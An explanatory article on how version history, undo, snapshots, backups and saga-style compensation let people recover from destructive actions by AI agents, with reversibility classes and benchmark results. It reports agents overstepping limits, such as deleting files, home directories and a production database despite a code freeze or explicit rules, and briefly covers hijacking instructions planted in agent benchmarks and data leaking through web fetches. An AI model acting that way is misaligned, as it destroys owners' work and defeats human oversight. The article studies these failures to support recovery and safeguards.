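# Version history and undo as recovery from destructive actions by AI agents

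## Agents, destructive actions and the ways software keeps earlier states

Version history and undo return a document, folder or database to an earlier state. Office programs and storage services had them long before AI agents existed, mainly for people who made mistakes or changed their minds. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. Agents sometimes delete or overwrite work that nobody asked them to touch, and whether the owner gets it back depends mostly on what other software had saved before the agent acted.

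In November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), the fullest account, reports that when he came back, the final syllabus for his autumn 2026 course and his constitutional law lecture notes from 2023 were missing. Claude had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, but had not made the edits. In a message, it reported the deletion and suggested trying Dropbox, the cloud storage service, and Baude recovered every file there.

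Baude told the story on X on 5 November as a warning to others. *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026) gives a Russian translation of the post, in which Baude says the deletion happened the previous day. It is still unclear what went wrong during the task. In its apology, quoted at the top of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude blamed "my own carelessness", but that does not identify the faulty step. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that it is also not public which Claude model Baude used or how it reached his files.

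### What an agent does to files

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. Each request is a tool call, such as "read this file", "write this text to that file" or "delete this volume". An agent can make dozens of these calls in a row without human approval, so people can leave it running unattended.

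*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) catalogues 536 tools that AI agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Under the paper's draft labels, 333 of these tools change nothing. The others can alter files, databases, access rights or published information, and a call to one of them is a destructive action when it deletes, overwrites or corrupts something the owner wanted to keep. The protocol lets a tool's maker flag it as "destructive", but the flag doesn't show whether a reverse operation exists, who may run it or for how long.

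A flag on the tool also cannot settle what a particular call will do, because that depends on the target. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once deleted most of a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, quoted by the developer and blogger Willison (2025), the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. On a Mac, `rm -rf` removes the listed folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three look like ordinary project folders, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's entire home directory, so including it extended a routine clean-up to everything stored there.

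Overwriting a file is easier to miss than deleting it, because a file of the same name remains in the same place. Rowe (2026) asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF into the folder that held its source text. The folder already contained a PDF of that name, and the conversion script wrote over it. Rowe's instruction was clear and Claude followed it, but the old PDF was lost. Rowe had no backup and no history in Git, the version-control program most programmers use. The trash was empty because the operating system does not move overwritten files there.

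Rewinding the conversation with an agent does not undo the changes it has made. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes an agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ), where *E*ₜ is the information in its context and *W*ₜ is the set of changes it has made to the outside world. Cutting off the end of the context always restores an earlier *E*ₜ, but whether an earlier *W*ₜ can also be restored depends on which actions the agent took.

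### One damaged document, five mechanisms

Suppose a 40-page document sits in a project folder. A backup ran at 02:00, and the storage system took a snapshot at 10:00. The owner last saved the document at 10:40. At 11:05 an agent asked to write a summary saves two pages under the document's name. At 11:06 it deletes the folder. The table defines each recovery mechanism and shows what the owner can recover with it after each step.

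| Mechanism | What it is | After the overwrite | After the folder's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Reversal of the latest operation or operations from a recorded list | All 40 pages, if the agent worked in an editor that is still open; otherwise nothing | The folder with the two-page file, if a file manager made the deletion and still lists it; otherwise nothing |
| Version history | A dated series of earlier states of a document or file, open to viewing or restoring while the service keeps them | The 40 pages as of 10:40 | The same, if the history outlives the deletion and the owner can reach it |
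| Soft delete | A mark on an item as deleted, while its data stay in place for a set time before erasure | Nothing | The folder, with the two-page file in it |
| Snapshot | A copy of a whole file system, volume or database as it stood at one moment | The 40 pages as of 10:00 | The folder and the 40 pages as of 10:00 |
| Backup | A copy kept apart from the original so that it survives the original's loss | The 40 pages as of 02:00 | The folder and the 40 pages as of 02:00 |

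Undo restores the most recent text, but it is the least dependable of the five methods for agent damage because each program records only the operations it performed. If an agent writes straight to the disk, the word processor has no record of the change, so pressing undo there reverses the owner's last edit or does nothing. Some systems for agents keep their own list. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, in which an undo component maintains a stack of the actions executed so far. A stack returns its latest entry first, which is the right order for undo. If an agent damages a file and then deletes the folder containing it, the folder has to be restored before anyone can repair the file.

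Asking the agent to improvise an undo is riskier, because the repair consists of further tool calls. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to reverse its own error.

An owner who has both soft delete and version history can restore the folder in the example and then pick the 10:40 version from the document's history. Soft delete alone would bring back the document with the agent's two pages in it, and version history alone might not help because the file and its history could be gone. News reports tend not to distinguish the two features. Cross credits Dropbox's "version history" with saving Baude's files, while the other accounts mention only Dropbox. Since Claude had deleted the files, Baude probably used soft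 delete to recover them from Dropbox's store of deleted items.

Recovery also depends on where the soft delete happens. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, organise his wife's desktop, and by his account it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photographs. Futurism quotes the agent as explaining that its script had run `rm -rf` on what should have been a separate, empty folder. That command bypasses the Mac's trash. According to NDTV, Time Machine (Apple's backup program) and disk recovery software failed to recover the photographs. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that holds deleted files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files began to load. The Mac's trash and iCloud's store of deleted files are both forms of soft delete, but only iCloud kept the files deleted from the command line.

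A snapshot protects equally well against overwriting and deletion because it holds the whole file system, but the owner still loses the edits made between 10:00 and 10:40. The greater danger is that snapshots are often stored in the same system as the original, where the same commands can affect them. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Code deleted two and a half years of records when it removed developer Alexey Grigorev's production database and its snapshots.

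A backup is usually older than a snapshot, and the owner in the example loses a morning's work by relying on one. But a backup can be stored far from the original. *CP-9 System Backup*, a control from the US standards institute NIST, includes an option to transfer copies to an alternate storage site. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, NIST's draft storage guidance (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), treats backups, snapshots and replication under separate headings. Replication keeps a second copy in step with the first, which protects against a broken disk. It offers little protection against an agent's deletions, because a folder deleted from the first copy soon disappears from the second. The same is true of a folder synchronised between two computers.

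Even a good version history fails as a backup if it is stored beside the files. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files while clearing out a test environment. According to InternetUA's retelling, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the environment contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the originals, and the clean-up followed them. It also destroyed much of the developer's Git repository. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. Cross cautions that nobody has independently verified the account. The mechanism is believable, though, because Git by default keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project.

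### Whole copies and recorded changes

Software can store earlier states as complete copies, or as one complete copy plus a record of the changes between states. Complete copies use more space but are faster to restore.

Let *S* be the size of a document, *d* the average size of a change and *n* the number of saved states. Storing every state as a whole copy takes *n* × *S* of space, while storing one copy plus the changes takes *S* + (*n* − 1) × *d*. For a 200-kilobyte document with 500 saved states and changes of about one kilobyte each, whole copies take 100 megabytes and recorded changes take about 0.7. Any state saved as a whole copy can be restored by reading that copy, but restoring from recorded changes means starting at the complete copy and applying up to 499 changes in order. One corrupted record can make every state beyond it unrecoverable.

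A common compromise is to store a complete copy at intervals. With one complete copy in every 50 states, the same document needs about 2.5 megabytes, and restoring any state means applying at most 49 changes.

Storing changes instead of full copies saves the least space when an agent overwrites a document. An agent can replace 40 pages with two in a single operation, but a record that can reverse it has to contain the 40 pages. A log entry with only the time and the file name is not enough to restore them. Waghmare and Sufi encountered a similar problem when they tested a tool for SQLite, a small database program. The tool made each update permanent before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had no open transaction to cancel. Their test program had saved the old values beforehand, and a reverse update using those values restored the data.

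Many snapshots preserve a complete earlier state without copying all the data. The storage system freezes the blocks of data in use when the snapshot is taken and writes later changes elsewhere. A new snapshot therefore takes up almost no space, but it grows as the live data change. Because the snapshot shares its unchanged blocks with the live data, a disk failure destroys both.

Recorded changes also help when several people work on a document. If a colleague adds a paragraph after the agent's mistake, software with a record of exactly what the agent changed can sometimes reverse that edit and keep the new paragraph. Restoring a full copy from before the mistake removes the new paragraph too.

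For an agent, a complete copy of an earlier state has to include more than files. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and working environment together to a checkpoint, a state saved earlier in the agent's work. Restoring only the files would leave the agent's context with records of edits that no longer exist.

### Retention, granularity and permissions

Saving an earlier state doesn't guarantee that it will help the person who needs it. Retention is how long the software keeps earlier states, or how many it keeps. If Davidov had called Apple after five weeks, the 30-day store would probably have been empty.

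Granularity means both the smallest unit that someone can restore separately and how closely spaced the saved states are. Waghmare and Sufi tested a web form that had saved only the first edit of a draft. In all three browsers they tried, reopening the page restored that edit but none of the later text.

Permissions determine who can restore a saved state and who can erase it. An agent allowed to delete both a folder and its snapshots can destroy the files and the means of recovering them in the same run of tool calls.

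## What it takes for an action to count as undone

Baude recovered every file from Dropbox, so the deletion was clearly undone. Other mistakes are harder to judge. If an agent books the wrong flight, it can cancel the ticket, but the airline may keep part of the fare. If it emails a salary list to the wrong client, it can delete the message from the sent folder, but the client still has the list.

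Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4, to distinguish such cases. The table gives the criterion for each class, an example tool from their registry, and how much freedom they suggest giving an agent.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | `git_diff_staged`, which shows the changes queued for the next Git commit | Act freely |
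| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the acting party may write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | `git_commit`, which saves the queued changes to the project's history | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | `create_table`, which adds a table to an SQLite database | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
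| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | `git_reset`, which empties the queue of changes | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nothing can recall or offset | `write_query`, which changes rows in an SQLite database | Never act alone |

Removing a newly created table doesn't always undo its creation, because with one common setting SQLite leaves an empty internal table behind. Emptying Git's staging area doesn't change the files, but if someone had staged only some of the changes in a file, adding the whole file back produces a different staging area. The database update is in R4 because a later `ROLLBACK` can't cancel it.

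A class describes what happens when the call succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover tools that malfunction. The class also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. For example, an unwanted thank-you email is R4 even though it is harmless, and an unwanted £50,000 order is R2 even though the 20% restocking fee comes to £10,000.

Since the effect of a call depends on its target, Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect and lower it for a call only when the arguments match a narrow, predefined form. The absence of an alarming keyword is not enough to lower the class, because a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise gets class R4.

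Whoever runs the agent can also lower an action's class by saving the prior state first. A `write_query` call can count as R1 if, before it runs, the system confirms that it has a copy of the old rows and has declared how to restore them and how long it will keep them. If the copy fails, the call goes back to R4. The classifier checks that someone has declared and confirmed the copy, but it doesn't make the copy or test whether it works. No copy can lower the class of a disclosure.

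### Three requirements for exact restoration

R1 is the only class in which a changed state returns to exactly what it was. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for R1, and an action that meets only one or two of them can still be impossible to reverse.

An action can be undone only if the prior state was recorded in full. Suppose an agent exports a spreadsheet to CSV, a plain-text table format, before editing it. The export keeps the values of one sheet but loses the formulas behind them, so the owner can't restore the original spreadsheet from it.

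The acting party must also have the authority to restore the prior state without anyone else's help. An audit log can meet the first requirement, but it doesn't grant this authority. Suppose an agent tidying up an organisation's accounts removes the last administrator. The log fully records the change, including the account, its old role and the time, but only an administrator can restore the role, and none is left. The organisation has to go to the provider's support staff, which puts the action in R3.

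Finally, an action counts as undone only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent publishes a company's results a day early and deletes the post four minutes later, the website is back as it was, but anyone who read the figures still knows them. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining undo with limits on the damage an agent can do. Its example of undo, deleting a sent Slack message, fails this requirement once someone outside the sender's control has read the message.

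The same requirement applies when people have acted on a change, even if nothing secret got out. An agent that cuts a shop's price from £90 to £9 can restore the old price an hour later, but the shop still has to decide what to do about the orders placed at £9.

Notifications are a less clear case. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may send an automatic email to every guest. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by whether the calendar entry can go back to its old time, and reserve R4 for calls whose purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. This is practical because many programs send notifications, and a stricter rule would put a lot of ordinary office work in R4. But a guest who has read the email and changed a train ticket has acted on the new time, which the third requirement seems to rule out. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

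### The registry and its labels

The registry's 536 tools come from 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. Waghmare and Sufi prepared these draft labels with AI assistance, and Sufi checked them by reviewing a sample of 150 tools from all five classes.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Tools in the review | Same class after review |
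|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 18 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |

He rated 148 of the tools and left two R2 tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

This validation is weak whatever its result. The only reviewer was a coauthor, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of the proposals contained errors. One put a browser search tool in R0 although it can write its output to a file. The paper doesn't treat the 50.7% match as an accuracy rate, because part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have observed a change, who could reverse it and whether a possible failure should count.

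The R1 figure is the most damaging. R1 is the only class in which the suggested rules let an agent change something without asking or having a budget, and the review confirmed only one of its 31 draft labels. It moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The reviewer may have been too strict, but a company that let its agents act freely on every tool with a draft R1 label would be relying on judgments that one of the authors no longer shared.

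The project's classifier passed all 738 tests of its rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. The tests therefore show that the program applies the labels consistently, but they don't check whether the labels are right.

### Why standard annotations miss compensation

Besides the "destructive" flag, MCP has hints for whether a tool only reads and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi used these three hints to sort tools into classes. Read-only tools are R0, and any other tools that reach the outside world are R4. Of the remaining tools, the destructive ones are R3 and the rest are R1.

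No combination of hints produces R2, because yes-or-no flags can't record what a compensating action would cost. Booking a hotel and emailing a newspaper both change something in the outside world, so these hints put both tools in R4, even though the booking can be cancelled for free until Friday.

The researchers found comparable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The class based on those hints differed from the registry's label for 118 tools (24.5%), and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. The 118 included all 13 comparable tools the registry labeled R2, with 11 classed as R4 and two as R1 based on their hints.

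Many of these differences would have no practical effect, because an agent has to ask before using either an R3 or an R4 tool. For 61 tools, though, whether the agent has to ask depends on which system is used. Under the hints, it would need approval for 41 tools that it could use without asking under the registry. The other 20 would need approval only under the registry, including ten that the hints describe as read-only and the registry places in R4. The comparison uses the draft labels that the review questioned, so it doesn't show which system is right about any particular tool.

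### Approval requests in recorded runs

A scheme like this might let agents interrupt people less, because they could go ahead with anything easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 1,112 of the runs came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The other 1,046 came from AgentDojo, where agents do office, banking and travel tasks, and most of the runs contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The researchers didn't rerun the agents, but counted how often each approval rule would have made the agent stop and ask across the 12,076 recorded calls.

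The simplest rule was to ask before every change. The class-based rule required asking before actions classed R2 to R4. Once the agent had read any data in a session, every call that could send data out also counted as R4 unless all its destinations were on an approved list.

The class-based rule did not reduce approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Customer-service tasks accounted for 1,819 of the requests under each rule, with identical counts for the airline, the shop and the telecoms company. This is probably because changing a booking or order is rarely an R1 action, which the class-based rule would allow without approval. The class-based rule would have triggered four fewer requests in office tasks and 13 more in tasks that used Slack.

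Saving copies in advance hardly helped either. The researchers simulated this for 59 calls that added text to files. Fifteen of the calls qualified, and all 15 files were restored exactly, but only one of those calls was in a run without an attack.

The suggested policy allows a pre-approved budget for R2 actions, so that an agent could, for example, make any booking with a cancellation fee below £20. The replay gave the agents no such budget, though having one could have reduced the number of requests.

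The class-based rule did better against attacks. The attacker's goal succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular call. The class-based rule would have stopped all 29 calls, compared with 18 for the simple rule and nine for a rule that asked only before severe actions. (That last rule needed just 1,087 approvals in the runs without an attack.) The 11 calls that the class-based rule caught and the simple rule missed all fetched web pages. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the requested address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the class-based rule stopped 18 calls, the same number as the simple rule. The gain therefore came from recognising that web fetches can disclose data, and sorting changes by how easily someone could reverse them added nothing.

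### Compensation and sagas

Databases could handle partly finished work long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. In the strict form, other users can't see its changes until it finishes, so the database can cancel it at any point before then and restore the prior state exactly. But the database has to lock the data involved, so a transaction that runs for hours can keep others who need that data waiting.

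*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other transactions can run in between. If the sequence can't be completed, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the part that has already run.

Call the steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their compensating actions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the full sequence of events is

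*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is itself a transaction and leaves nothing behind when it fails.

A trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne is an example of how this works. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the same route and a $5,000 budget to illustrate its system, but the prices and fees here are invented.

| Step | Price | Compensating action | Fee |
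|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel the ticket | $200 |
| *T*₂: Berlin hotel, four nights | $600 | Cancel the room | None |
| *T*₃: train to Cologne | $80 | Return the ticket | $20 |
| *T*₄: Cologne hotel, two nights | $260 | Cancel the room | $130 |
| *T*₅: flight home from Cologne | $950 | Not needed, as the booking fails | None |

The agent completes four bookings for $1,840 and then finds that the flight home is full. It cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight, in that order. The traveller gets $1,490 back. No booking remains, but the budget for the next attempt is $350 smaller, at $4,650, and the seat on the outward flight may be gone or cost more by then.

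The reverse order matters if something interrupts the cancellations. If the agent stops after cancelling the Cologne hotel and the train, the traveller still has a flight to Berlin and a room there, which is part of a usable trip. An agent that cancelled the outward flight first could leave the traveller with two hotel rooms and no way to reach them.

The order of the bookings matters even more. If the agent had tried to book the scarce flight home first, a failure would have cost nothing. It makes sense to start with the steps that are likely to fail and leave those with high cancellation fees until late. A non-refundable ticket should come as late as possible. arc42's *saga pattern*, a short reference entry on software design, calls such a step the pivot. Once the pivot succeeds, the saga can only go forwards, so the program should be able to repeat each later step until it succeeds.

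*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) defines compensation as undoing a transaction's effects semantically, without physically restoring an earlier state. The result has to be consistent, but it may differ from what the database would have contained if the transaction had never run. According to arc42, audit records also remain, along with anything others observed in the meantime. In the example, the hotel's system will show a booking and a cancellation where it previously had no entry.

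For a system that many people write to, compensation is often better than restoring an earlier state, even when an exact copy of that state exists. Cancelling one room at the Berlin hotel leaves other guests' reservations alone, while restoring the hotel's whole database to the previous morning would erase every reservation made since.

For an action to count as undone, someone has to decide which remaining differences are acceptable. A traveller with a $5,000 budget may accept a $350 loss to get out of a booking, while someone who had saved up for the trip may not. R2 depends on this acceptance, so the same booking tool can belong in different classes for different people.

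### Compensation and rollback in agent systems

SagaLLM applies sagas to plans that several language-model agents carry out together. It sits between the agents and the application and stores three things outside the models' context: the application's data, such as bookings; a log of every operation with its inputs, results and compensating action; and a graph of dependencies, such as hotel dates that depend on the flight. When a step fails, the system uses the graph to find which later steps need compensation. For travel, it also saves the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines that an agent may need to cancel a booking.

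Chang and Geng say they keep outside records because models tend to lose track of what has already happened. In March 2025 they gave four models planning problems that changed halfway through. In one, about collecting wedding guests from Boston's airport, an accident at 1 pm tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver, Pat, leaving for the airport at about 1 pm, although under the original schedule Pat had arrived there at 12:40. A model that is wrong about the past in this way could easily compensate for steps that never happened, or miss ones that did.

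The paper reports that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but it also describes the plan by OpenAI's o1 as workable, if imprecise, so the difference between the two is smaller than the first claim implies. The evidence is worked cases from four planning problems, with no success rates. The central claim about compensation is largely untested, because the agents planned dinners and car journeys and never had to get a refund from an airline.

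STRATUS, the system with the undo stack, aims for exact restoration instead. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it to repair failures in cloud services without human help. Their worry was that an agent would make a broken service worse. They measure the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

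Before each attempted repair, the agent records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is higher than before the repair, the undo component reverses the changes. Otherwise they stay. In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15, rises to 22 while the service is off for an upgrade, and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS reverses the changes, which returns the severity to 15.

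STRATUS can undo an agent's work only if every change has a reliable reverse, so it refuses actions that lack one or replaces them with something recoverable. When an agent asks to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume. Many other changes are easy to reverse because cloud platforms such as Kubernetes work from a written description of how the system should look and keep adjusting the live system to match. To reverse a change, the undo component supplies the old description. STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, so that reversing one agent's work doesn't overwrite another's.

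With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine of the 13 failures in AIOpsLab, a test suite of simulated cloud failures, while the next best agent repaired six. On a second suite, ITBench, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 (50%), compared with a 9.2% success rate for that suite's own agent. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and 88 cents per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 seconds and 21 cents for the next best agent.

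Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what helped. With a single attempt per problem, STRATUS repaired two of the 13 failures. When it could retry but had to start from the state its last attempt had left, it repaired three. When it restored the original state before retrying, it repaired nine. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that rollback can help an agent finish its task as well as limit the damage. The ITBench result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected components, and real faults often persist.

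The formal guarantee also does not cover everything customers experience. The proof that severity never rises above its starting level applies only to the states that other agents see between repairs. In the example, the service was switched off during the upgrade. A customer whose payment failed at that moment was an outside observer, and restoring the configuration does not fix the failed payment. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo cannot be achieved where outside interactions are involved, and that some operations will need compensation.

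There is also little evidence yet from real services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability and scaling, lists rollback of agent actions among its recommended practices. It finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and includes only one study of agent applications in production.

Before an agent acts, POLAR looks for a way to reverse the action, whereas STRATUS undoes changes after they have gone wrong. People who know the application first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Some tools have an exact inverse, some can be reversed while a stated condition holds, and some allow compensation at a loss. The other two categories, tools that permanently use something up and tools that affect the outside world, score zero.

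For a compensable action, the score is *w* × (1 − *l*), where *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *l* is the weight of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. A confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give 0.855. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. Fees therefore don't add up in the score. Four bookings that score 0.855 each also score 0.855 together, although the traveller would pay four cancellation fees to undo them.

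The airline domain in POLAR's tests contains no exact inverses. An agent can cancel a reservation and make the same booking again, but the new booking has a different reservation number. By the standard of R1, even this small difference means the rebooking counts as compensation rather than restoration.

*POLAR* reports results for six models on the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, and the average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, where 1 is a perfect score, while the two strongest models scored lower. Most models did worse on retail tasks. The retail score of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. *POLAR* also tests a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions, which raised the airline scores of the four weaker models and lowered the retail scores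 of all but one.

It isn't clear that POLAR's search for a way to undo actions caused the airline gains. In a separate test with one small model, the researchers set POLAR to accept only exact inverses. The airline domain has none, so this meant refusing almost every change. The model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so a program that simply refused changes might have done just as well.

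The retail results show a different problem. There, POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods. These actions are hard to reverse, but the customer had probably asked for many of them. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this by letting a person explicitly authorise an R4 action. POLAR also has a mode that asks the user for consent, but its surviving test records are too inconsistent to show whether asking would have recovered the lost points.

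## Why missing rollback makes agent mistakes costlier

Asking a person before each risky call protects work only if the person reads the request and refuses the bad ones. The case for keeping prior states rests largely on evidence that this often fails. It has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes take destructive actions even after someone has told them not to.
2. They act faster than people can check.
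3. People therefore often notice the damage only after it has happened.
4. By then, the owner can get the work back only if a prior state still exists.

If these premises hold, the same mistake does more harm in a tool without rollback than in one with it. The last premise is nearly true by definition, but we need evidence to show how often owners have a prior state to restore.

### Instructions do not stop every destructive action

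In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. The project was under a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, where users publicly report software problems. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They developed their labels by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack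 an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

The model's own errors contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, and in 56 it failed to follow an instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports. In 28, some of which are also among the 38, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context because the surrounding program had shortened a long conversation to make room. A model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't fix that, because the instruction is no longer in its context. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions and then deleted more than 200 emails.

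Software can enforce a rule without relying on the model, but the rule has to cover every way of doing the damage. A filter that blocks `rm` doesn't block `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. Some rules don't work at all. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a developer who gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, rules against dangerous commands, including ones that delete Git branches. The program listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

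An incident report can also be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues tested the reported causes by rebuilding 96 incidents offline and running agents on them. Nearly every rebuild had a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. In the Replit rebuild, a user asks an agent to repair a demo application during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 records. The agents did this in about half of the sessions. In the control version, the tests used a temporary database, and no records were lost in any of the 15 sessions.

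Across all the rebuilds, agents based on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Wang and colleagues then tried remedies on the rebuilds where each model had failed most consistently. When the user's message restated the rule, agents still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, causing harm in one of 40 sessions.

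These percentages come from environments containing a known trap, so they are far higher than the rates to expect in ordinary use. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds where the researchers could test it, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same set.

### Agents outpace the people checking them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of around 45 seconds before it stops or someone stops it. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will read every command in a stretch that long.

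New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started work, and anything it has already deleted can be recovered only if a copy exists.

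Reading an agent's approval requests doesn't always show what the agent will do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative requests like this in 31 reports and automatic approval in 80.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People examined an agent's work more or less closely depending on their trust in it, the importance of the task and how much time they had. The researchers warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, and that a program shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond what the agent should have done.

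### People often find out too late

To study when people notice an agent's mistakes, Yan screened about a hundred of 1,161 GitHub issues about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, and reconstructed 30 episodes step by step. Nobody noticed before the agent acted. In nine episodes the person noticed during the action, in five after it but before it had further effects, and in 16 only after damage had occurred.

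The zero partly reflects how Yan selected episodes. Yan included an episode only if the agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences, so a case where the user spotted a bad command and refused it would probably not have qualified. The sample also favours well-documented cases, and Yan did all the coding alone. Still, most of these users were experienced developers with access to logs and Git, and more than half of them noticed the problem only after it had done damage.

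Zhong and colleagues found that, where a report made the timing clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. A user who immediately notices an empty folder is still too late to prevent the deletion. But noticing quickly helps with recovery, because fewer saved states have expired and the user has done less new work since the damage.

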